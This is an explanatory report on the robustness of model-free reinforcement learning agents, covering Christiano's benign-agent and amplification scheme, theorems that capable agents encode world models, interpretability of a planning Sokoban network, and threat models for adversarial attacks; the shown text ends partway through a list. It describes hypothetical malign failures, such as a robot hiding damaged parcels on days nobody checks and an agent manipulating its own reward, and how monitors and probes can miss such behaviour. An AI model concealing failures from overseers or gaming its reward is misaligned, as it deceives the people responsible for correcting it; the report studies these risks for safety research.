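# Robustness of Benign and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents in Adversarial Environments

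## Model-free learning, benign agents and the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots and software agents. An agent trained this way tends to behave well in situations like those it was trained in. Its robustness is how well it behaves in other situations, especially those an adversary has chosen to make it fail.

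A *model-free* agent learns what to do from the rewards it has experienced, without building an explicit model of its environment to plan with. A *benign* agent does not use its abilities for ends its overseer would reject, though it may still fail through incompetence. This use of "benign" comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2017 Christiano proposed a way to train agents that are benign, model-free and as capable as any rival. He pointed out that the proposal needs agents that stay benign on every input, including those chosen by an adversary, and that nobody knew how to train one. Most research on adversarial robustness in reinforcement learning is relevant to this problem, whether or not the researchers had the proposal in mind.

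### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines with five components. For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, the set of states describes where the robot is, what it holds and where the people are, and the set of actions includes moving, lifting and putting down. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s, a), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, scores each step. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

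A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The return is the total discounted reward that the policy collects:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value, and no policy can collect a return above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Since chance enters into what happens, designers compare policies by their expected return. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

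Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) )

In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Anyone who knows the transition rule can solve this equation by calculation alone. They start with any guess at Q, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes are enough to bring it below one percent of its initial size. But the robot's builders seldom know the transition rule.

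### Learning with and without a model

A model-based agent first estimates the missing transition rule. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, then plans as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. This takes more memory. A warehouse with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million transition probabilities, whereas its Q-function is a table of only ten thousand numbers. Model-free methods learn the Q-function or the policy directly.

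Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, keeps a running estimate of the table. After each step the agent knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it got and the state s′ it reached. It then nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 0.1. This step gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, becoming 5.5. The update doesn't need the transition rule, because the environment supplies a sample from it each time the agent acts, and enough samples replace the average in Bellman's equation.

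Policy-gradient methods dispense with the table too. They adjust the parameters θ of the policy, typically the weights of a neural network, so that actions from high-return episodes become more probable. The reason this needs no model is a short piece of algebra. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every environment term, because none of them contains θ. With G for the episode's return, the update is

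θ ← θ + α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Ronald Williams published this rule as REINFORCE in 1992. Proximal policy optimization, a 2017 method that developers later used widely to train language models, is a fairly close descendant.

Chen and colleagues follow the convention that an algorithm is model-free if it needs much less memory than a full description of the environment would take. This definition leaves open whether a large network trained this way learns a predictor of its environment in its weights. The practical difference for safety is that a designer can read what a model-based planner predicts an action will lead to, and veto the action before the robot takes it. A Q-table holds only scores and a policy network gives only preferences among actions, so the designer has no readable prediction to check.

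Model-free methods, like most of machine learning, also optimize an average. The expected return weights the reward in each state by how often the agent visits it. If the robot spends one ten-millionth of its (discounted) time in some state, the reward it earns there can change its expected return by at most one ten-millionth of the maximum. A designer can make a disaster in that state matter to the expected return by attaching an enormous penalty to it, but an agent that never reaches the state during training never receives the penalty, and so never learns from it.

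The same holds where people supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots polite and harmless, people judge a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts probability toward safer outputs. This benefits ordinary users, but harmful outputs still have some probability, and an adversary will search for inputs that make them likely.

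### Christiano's scheme for benign model-free agents

Christiano's March 2017 proposal starts from a human expert H, who is slow and assumed to be benign. A learning algorithm turns H's judgements into a reward function, and reinforcement learning trains an agent A on that reward. If the training is robust, A remains benign on inputs unlike those in training, though it may be incompetent on them. The agent can perform a task only if H can perform it and the algorithm can learn it, so A is less capable than H, but faster.

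Repeating this step alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, so Christiano added a second step, amplification. H gets an hour to think about each decision and can ask A thousands of questions during that hour. This combination, written Hᴬ, takes thousands of times as many resources to run as A, and the hope is that it makes much better decisions. Hᴬ then becomes the overseer, and its judgements provide the reward for training a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A and is more capable. H assisted by A⁺ is a better overseer still, and the cycle repeats.

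The argument that every agent in the sequence is benign uses induction. It starts with H, which is benign. If the overseer is benign and both reward learning and robust training work, then the agent it trains is benign. If an agent is benign and amplification works, then the overseer built from it is benign. Christiano had not formalized either step and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. For the induction to hold, robust training must produce an agent that is benign on all inputs, which is the hard part of the whole problem. The induction gives a reason to think that someone who could train such an agent once, with an overseer smarter than the agent, could keep doing so as the agents improve.

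Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the amplification step. He argued that if many small agents together understand something that none of them understands alone, the whole does not inherit their alignment. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the room ordered dinner, the person's taste in food would not influence the order. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, which a designer can look for, and not merely from combining parts. The two disagree about whether people can break difficult thinking into pieces that an overseer can follow, and arguments from robustness do not settle that question.

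Even if each step nearly works, small errors can compound. Suppose the first agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being malign, and each round can double that chance. After ten rounds, it could exceed one in a thousand. After twenty, the upper bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing. Doubling may well be too optimistic. If H consults A a thousand times for one decision, and a single malign answer is enough to spoil the decision, then an error rate of one in a million per answer becomes about one in a thousand per decision in a single round. If A⁺ inherits that rate, the next overseer will go wrong more often than not.

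In 2016 Christiano suggested drawing three agents instead of one and having them confer and vote on what to do. If each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of going bad, two or more go bad about three times in a million. This assumes that good agents can recognize one another's good proposals, that a bad agent is not much cleverer than the good ones, and that failures are independent. If a particular input makes the agent fail nearly every time, all three copies fail together and the vote does not help. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, but they are the main concern when an adversary chooses the input.

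The scheme had to be efficient as well as safe, since a developer under competitive pressure would otherwise skip it. Christiano's illustrative target was an overhead of 20 percent. Reward learning and robustness might slow training by 10 percent, and the overseer would add another 10 percent if the algorithm called it once for every 10,000 calls to the agent and each call took a thousand times as much computation. Training a whole sequence of agents can also be manageable. If each takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier ones together add 25 percent to the training time of the last. A more efficient variant uses a single agent that helps to define its own reward while it trains. This could lead to a bad equilibrium in which the agent manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward encourages more manipulation. Consulting an older copy of the agent is one way to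 avoid this.

Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%", and called the scheme extremely incomplete. He thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether anyone could make agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. The estimate covers only components that learn by model-free methods. He expected model-based agents that plan extensively to be a separate obstacle.

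### Benign and malign failures

The meaning of "benign" is less settled than the induction suggests. Christiano's shortest definition, in his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, is that "a benign agent optimizes in accordance with our preferences." In discussion he explained the opposite term, malign, as actively optimizing for something bad, and he accepted that a benign agent could still cause a disaster through incompetence. When a critic objected that an AI can hardly count as benign if it lets other AIs' manipulative messages through to its user, Christiano replied that it can, just as a window is benign though it does not protect anyone from what comes through it. The term thus describes what an agent is aiming at and does not imply protection from an attacker.

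In the same essay Christiano conceded that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. A corrigible agent helps its overseers to notice and fix its mistakes, stay informed, and remain in control. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would want the error corrected, so small faults tend to shrink, whereas an induction on "benign" would have to carry them from one step to the next. This helps with gradual drift but not with an input that switches the corrigible behaviour off, and *Corrigibility* grants that learned corrigibility can itself fail to be robust.

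By February 2018, Christiano had divided failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle something new. For example, the warehouse robot misjudges its distance from a strip of reflective tape and drives into a shelf. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an unintended goal. For example, the robot has learned that damaged parcels lower its reward, so it hides them in the back room on days when nobody checks there. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones, partly because they require intelligence. Training develops a capable part of a network only by exercising it, so the part that causes a malign failure must have been active during training, when an overseer might notice it.

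Christiano acknowledged that the boundary between making an incompetent mistake and working toward something a person does not want is blurry. Suppose a system predicts what the person wants, then searches all possible plans for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an incompetent mistake, but a powerful search will find the plans that exploit it, and the system will then work hard toward something the person does not want. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour would make the boundary clearer, but called this hope highly speculative.

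An adversary also blurs the distinction between benign and malign failures. Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities and noted that the resulting behaviour may serve an attacker. Someone who knows about the reflective tape can lay it so that the robot parks across the fire exit. The harmful aim is the attacker's, but the outcome for the people in the building is as bad as if the robot had planned it. So whoever has to make an agent safe in a hostile setting cannot set benign failures aside as Christiano did. His narrower focus suits the question of whether AI systems will turn against their overseers of their own accord.

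### The typical case and the worst case

Suppose an agent fails on one input in ten million, and each episode presents one input at random. An adversary who knows the failing input can cause a failure in one episode by presenting it. A tester who runs a million random episodes has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any failure, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1, and would need about 30 million episodes to raise that chance to 95 percent.

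Average scores don't expose the fault either. Suppose the agent's return averages 80, varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10, and drops to zero when the agent fails. The failures lower the average by 0.000008. Running a million episodes gives an estimate of the average that is accurate only to within about 0.01, a margin more than a thousand times larger than the drop.

Testers who sample at random are measuring the expected return over some distribution D of inputs, and the adversary cares about the minimum over a set X of inputs within reach:

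typical case: E( R(π, x) ), with x drawn from D

worst case: min over x in X of R(π, x)

Here R(π, x) is the return of policy π on input x. The worst case does not depend on the distribution. Making the bad input ten times rarer cuts the expected number of failures in a million random episodes tenfold, but it does not change the worst case as long as the input stays in X.

Judging by the worst case can mislead. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, routinely solves optimization problems with millions of variables, but it takes exponentially long on some contrived problems and would look useless if judged by them. Its users can ignore those problems because nobody is trying to feed them one. Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on whether someone is trying to bring it about. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists "You're being optimized against" among the situations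 that may call for assuming things go as badly as they could. In its example, ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, and the AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. The designers of a software agent are in the same position when someone writes a web page to hijack it. An isolated agent that works only on inputs its owners generate is closer to the simplex method, but connecting it to the internet would change that.

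No agent can earn a good return on every input, since some situations are hopeless for any agent. Christiano therefore set a much weaker target for the worst case. The agent may fail, but it must never produce an output that a sufficiently smart overseer would diagnose as catastrophic. Even this target requires a judge who can recognize a catastrophe and a better way to find bad inputs than waiting for them to turn up. Christiano had earlier assumed an oracle as the judge, and in 2018 he listed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to find bad inputs.

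## Does a model-free agent lack a world model?

The term "model-free" describes how an agent is trained, and the trained agent may still contain a predictor of its environment. This matters for safety because a designer who could recover the predictor could check where the agent's actions lead. It also matters because an agent that can foresee the results of its actions is better able to pursue an unintended goal competently, which is what makes a failure malign.

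In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without any internal representation. The success of model-free agents seemed to support this. Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. The theorems on the subject define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of the transition rule P(s′ | s, a) with bounded error.

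### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent capable enough at a wide range of goals must encode a world model, however it was trained. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal. The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a sequence, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

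A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, it satisfies

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max over π of P(π achieves ψ)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent achieves it at least 72 percent of the time. The definition places no conditions on the agent's architecture or training, but it requires the bound to hold for each goal, not just on average.

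Suppose an observer wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to take action a in s 25 times. For the first, the agent must begin with action a, and it succeeds if s′ follows at most k times out of 25. For the second, it must begin with some other action b, and it succeeds if s′ follows more than k times. The agent can't influence how often s′ follows, so the best it can do is choose the alternative more likely to succeed, and its first action shows which one it chose.

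The observer repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" while k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of occurrences, which is close to 25p. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of p. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.1 it can afford the worse bet only if that bet has at least a 47 percent chance of winning. Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

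|P̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial adds two links to the goal and the opening action adds one, so 25 trials make a goal of depth 51. For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the error bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The observer learns from the agent's choices alone that the probability lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Deeper goals give more precision and can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 501 still lets the observer estimate the same probability to within 0.1.

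Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" does not show that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, though it is often cited as proof of this. The "model" in the theorem is just a deterministic policy, and a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify.

### Rare transitions

For a transition of probability 0.001, the same agent gives a bound of about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself. Such a transition has a 97.5 percent chance of never occurring in 25 trials, so the agent does best to bet on zero occurrences. It would make the same bet for any probability below about 0.027, so the procedure records the probability as zero whether the transition happens once in a thousand attempts, once in forty, or never. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require an agent competent at goals more than 2,200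 links deep.

Richens and colleagues conclude that for any finite depth or nonzero failure rate, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent does not have to learn. The agent may still know about them, because a loose bound reflects only what these particular bets reveal. But an adversary can look for transitions that the agent has not learned. Suppose that lifting a certain crate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down the shelf above it. A warehouse robot that lifts the crate a few times a year can do well without knowing this. If someone keeps sending the crate back to be moved, the chance that the shelf collapses within a thousand lifts is 63 percent.

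### Short-sighted agents and single-task agents

Theorem 1 gives nothing useful for agents that are competent only at goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this limitation is not just an artifact of the proof. They consider *myopic* agents, which optimize only for the immediate outcome of their next action. No procedure can extract even partial information about any transition probability from an optimal myopic agent's policy, so the smallest error bound it can guarantee is 1, the full range of a probability.

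An agent with one-step goals needs only to rank its actions by how likely they are to succeed. If it chooses action a over action b to reach s′, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there, but the choice would be the same whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.002 and 0.001. Goals that chain several steps force the agent to compare one probability with a combination of others, so its choices reveal the sizes of those probabilities.

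The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many goals. Much of model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent on one fixed reward, and an observer cannot pose an either-or question to a Q-table with no input for goals. The result applies more naturally to agents that follow instructions.

### Agents that randomize or see only part of the state

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees the whole state. Policy-gradient methods usually produce agents that sample their actions from learned probabilities, and most real agents see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, though this involved a trade-off.

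For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, with N trials and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the bound becomes

|P̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

With 25 trials and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.19 for a transition of probability 0.5, compared with 0.105 before. For a transition of probability 0.001, it gives about 0.07, which is seventy times the probability. The last two terms don't shrink with p, so the guarantee weakens most for rare transitions.

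The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. Its goals still refer to the true states, so it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. With no time limit, wandering at random achieves these goals as often as any other way of moving, and the agent needs knowledge only for its opening bet. It may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A robot whose reward depends on what its camera shows is closer to that case.

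Cifuentes also simplified the questions. Written out in full, the original either-or goal for 25 trials lists more than 33 million possible patterns of outcomes. For an agent that does not randomize, it is enough to offer two alternatives, making the transition happen r times in a row or avoiding it s times in a row. The agent then compares p^r with (1 − p)^s, where p is the transition's probability, and varying r and s narrows down p.

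### Agents that are competent only in places

The assumption of competence at every goal is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent's policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does one task 99 percent as well as the best policy has a relative success of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, on a goal that requires the task a hundred times in succession.

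Richens and colleagues had encountered this problem in their own experiment, which used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell with goal depth at the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging for getting a rough picture of what an agent knows, but less so for robustness, because an adversary will choose the transitions on which the model is wrong.

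Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. They test an agent on goals whose best achievable success depends on a single transition. Where the agent passes, the error of the extracted probability satisfies

|P̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

For δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this bound is about 0.043 when p is 0.5, which improves on the earlier bound of 0.105. When p is 0.001, it is about 0.012, which is worse than the earlier bound of 0.007. To certify a transition, the designer must also know its true probability beforehand, or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data.

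Their maze experiment used agents that planned with a model estimated from limited experience. When the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions in a maze of 625 states, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An adversary who could place the objects would choose uncertified transitions. Watching the agent would not necessarily expose this weakness. Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

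### Coping with changed conditions

All these results concern new goals in an unchanged environment, but an adversary may change the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already studied agents that keep one objective while the environment shifts. They modelled a shift as an intervention on one of the environment's variables, such as fixing its value or adding noise to it, and told the agent which shift had occurred. They call an agent robust if its regret, meaning how far its expected score falls below the best policy's, stays under a limit for every such shift and every random mixture of them.

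Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all environments of the kind they studied, such an agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which, and how strongly. An observer again finds switching points, this time by mixing interventions in varying proportions and noting the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal. Otherwise, its error grows in proportion to the agent's regret while the regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these shifts.

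Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as the doctor's judgement of a patient's risk, which does not alter the patient's condition. This excludes the Markov decision processes of ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these processes but did not prove it.

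Coping with changed conditions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a forklift's motor and its warning lamp always come on together. A robot can predict both perfectly, and achieve any goal that depends on them, without knowing whether the motor switches on the lamp or the lamp the motor. But if someone disconnects the lamp, a robot that doesn't know which causes which may drive in front of a moving forklift. An agent can therefore contain an accurate world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem and still be vulnerable to an attacker who tampers with a single part of its environment.

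### A network that learned to plan

A policy's choices can show that it encodes information about the world, but not how the agent makes those choices. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the inside of a DRC network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning from 250 million moves. Such networks solve more puzzles when given extra time before acting, which suggests planning, but a collection of learned habits might produce the same effect.

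Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, so much of the information must have come from the network's own computation. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

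The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that ran into obstacles with longer ones that worked. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's internal values. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes. They added the probe's pattern for "never steps here" along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 30 percent. In 200 other levels, they tried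 to make the player push a box the long way round, which worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning in another network of the same type to particular weights. Some of the network's channels, each holding one number per square, mark where a box or the player will move in a given direction. The weights connecting these channels extend a route by one square in the direction of the move, which amounts to part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and cancel it. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

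Their results also suggest caution about probes. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the player in 53 percent of attempts, while using a probe to do this worked in 21 percent. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe used to monitor an agent's intentions could also rely on such channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a small difference between the network's training reward and what its planning favours. Training penalized every step, but the route channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because shorter routes connect to their targets first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. They describe the difference as benign and present the network as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.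 A malign failure would also involve internal planning towards a goal that differs from the training reward, but the goal would be worse.

Planning is easier to find in Sokoban because the game has no randomness, the player sees the whole board, and the network's layout matches the grid. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a version of Pac-Man and from a network with a different architecture. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

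### What "model-free" says about safety

The Sokoban network plans, even though it learned by a model-free method. A designer therefore cannot tell from the training algorithm alone whether an agent is an extensive planner, which Christiano treated as a separate obstacle.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy their definition. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table, though looking up an entry involves no prediction. The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban network, which pursues one fixed objective, but inspecting and altering the network's internal values has produced evidence that it plans.

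Richens and colleagues hope that designers will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety. For even a small warehouse, this would mean estimating millions of transition probabilities, with up to 25 questions for each. The result would describe how the warehouse works, which may differ from what the agent expects. To recover the agent's expectations, the observer must assume that it acts almost optimally given those expectations. In either case, the estimates have the largest relative errors for rare transitions, which may matter most for safety. An explicit model would be easier to inspect, but it would also give an attacker another target.

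## Saying what the adversary can do and what counts as a catastrophe

No agent can withstand an adversary who can do anything, so calling an agent robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the adversary can do. Testers do best to write the threat model before they attack the agent, because afterwards it is tempting to rule out whichever attack worked.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) specifies what the adversary knows, can change and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also considers whether the attack happens during training or after deployment. One possible threat model for the warehouse robot is that someone with a copy of its policy can stick up to three strips of reflective tape on the floor before a shift, and wants the robot to block the fire exit. The limit of three strips is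 the adversary's budget. A robot that withstands this adversary may still fail against someone who can reach its camera.

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it, though they may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers often assume it so as to find the worst case.

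### What the adversary can change

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks controllers that had learned to respect safety limits, including one for a simulated car. At each step, the adversary could change every number in the car's observation by at most ε, with ε no higher than 0.007. It had no access to the controller's network and sent the controller no test inputs, but it had 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and a similar environment to practise in. In other tasks, recordings of a controller other than the target usually worked about as well.

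**Actions.** An adversary may also change the agent's action after the agent chooses it. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes two ways to limit this. The adversary may either replace the action occasionally or disturb it slightly at every step. Suppose a hijacked motor controller has a 1 percent chance of replacing each of the robot's commands with the worst possible one. Over 300 steps, the chance of at least one such command is 95 percent. To pick the worst command, the adversary must know the robot's current state and what each command would do.

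An adversary that attacks the **dynamics** changes what the agent's actions lead to. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, lets an adversary alter a simulated robot's body or surroundings within a set range, so the robot's torso length might change from 0.3 to 0.5. It also lets a language model choose disturbances, given only the task, the current state and the reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. Altered dynamics can change the outcome even when the agent's decision stays the same.

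**Other players.** Gu and colleagues built a task in which one robot arm works at a door while a second arm gets in its way. The second arm can make any movement its joints allow, and it may have no information beyond what it can observe. Teammates can also be a danger. Zhu and colleagues used white-box knowledge to falsify the observations of m agents in a team, each by at most ε. They proved that the added one-step safety cost has an upper bound that grows with m²ε, so compromising three agents instead of one multiplies the bound by nine. In one of their experiments with a six-agent team, the actual cost grew more slowly, from 8.3 to 21.4.

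An adversary can choose the level before an episode starts and not intervene after that. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that choose an environment's parameters from a permitted set, typically once per episode. For the warehouse robot, the set might contain every arrangement of the existing shelves that leaves aisles at least a metre wide. An adversary could use a record of the robot's past scores to choose well, without seeing its network.

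An adversary who supplies the training simulator could report false rewards, up to a fixed limit on the total change. This attack works only during training, because a trained policy no longer uses the reward. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most published attacks target states, through observations, the environment or training data, and fewer target rewards or actions.

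A single adversary may combine several of these powers. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models an attacker who can, within each step, change the true state, then the observation, then the action, then the reward. A threat model has to specify which of these the attacker can change.

### The best policy against the worst permitted adversary

With Ξ for the set of permitted adversaries and R(π, ξ) for the return of policy π against adversary ξ, the general objective is

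max over π of ( min over ξ in Ξ of E( R(π, ξ) ) )

The designer picks the policy, and the adversary then does as much damage as the set Ξ allows, so the result depends largely on Ξ. If the adversary may replace the whole camera image, it can show the robot the same blank picture at every step, and no policy can guarantee a better result than one that ignores the camera. According to the 2024 survey, training with an extremely large set ends in a trivial policy that chooses every action with equal probability. If the set is very small, the agent trains only against weak attacks and gains little robustness. The designer should therefore base Ξ on what attackers can plausibly do rather than on what makes the problem easy to solve.

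### Measuring harm separately from the score

The objective measures only return, and an attack can do harm without lowering it. When Zhu and colleagues compromised three of the six agents in a simulated robot-hand task, the safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4. The reward was 626.6, slightly above the 618.7 the agents earned without an attack, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. Fan and colleagues found a similar result with the simulated car. Its return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, while its average safety cost, the number of steps it spent speeding, rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode.

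Safety costs can also be misleading, because an attack that ends episodes early leaves less time for cost to build up. In a drone task, stronger attacks nearly tripled the cost per step, from 0.092 to 0.264, but they also raised the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 percent, so beyond a certain strength the total cost fell as the attack got stronger. In the driving task, collisions and leaving the road ended the episode and added no cost. Fan and colleagues therefore report how often episodes end early alongside the costs. For a real robot on an indoor track, they counted each step it missed after leaving the track as a violation.

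Safety constraints also usually apply to an average, since the standard formulation maximizes expected return while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. If the cost is the number of serious collisions per episode and d is 0.01, the agent may have, on average, ten serious collisions in a thousand episodes. A limit on the average might be acceptable for speeding, but not for an outcome that must never happen.

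### Christiano's catastrophe oracle

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (May 2016) treats catastrophes separately from the reward. Each episode produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designer can ask an oracle, for example a quality-assurance analyst, whether any transcript is catastrophic. The oracle also judges invented transcripts, so the agent can learn about disasters that have never happened, and Christiano built a training procedure on this. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the oracle.

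The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
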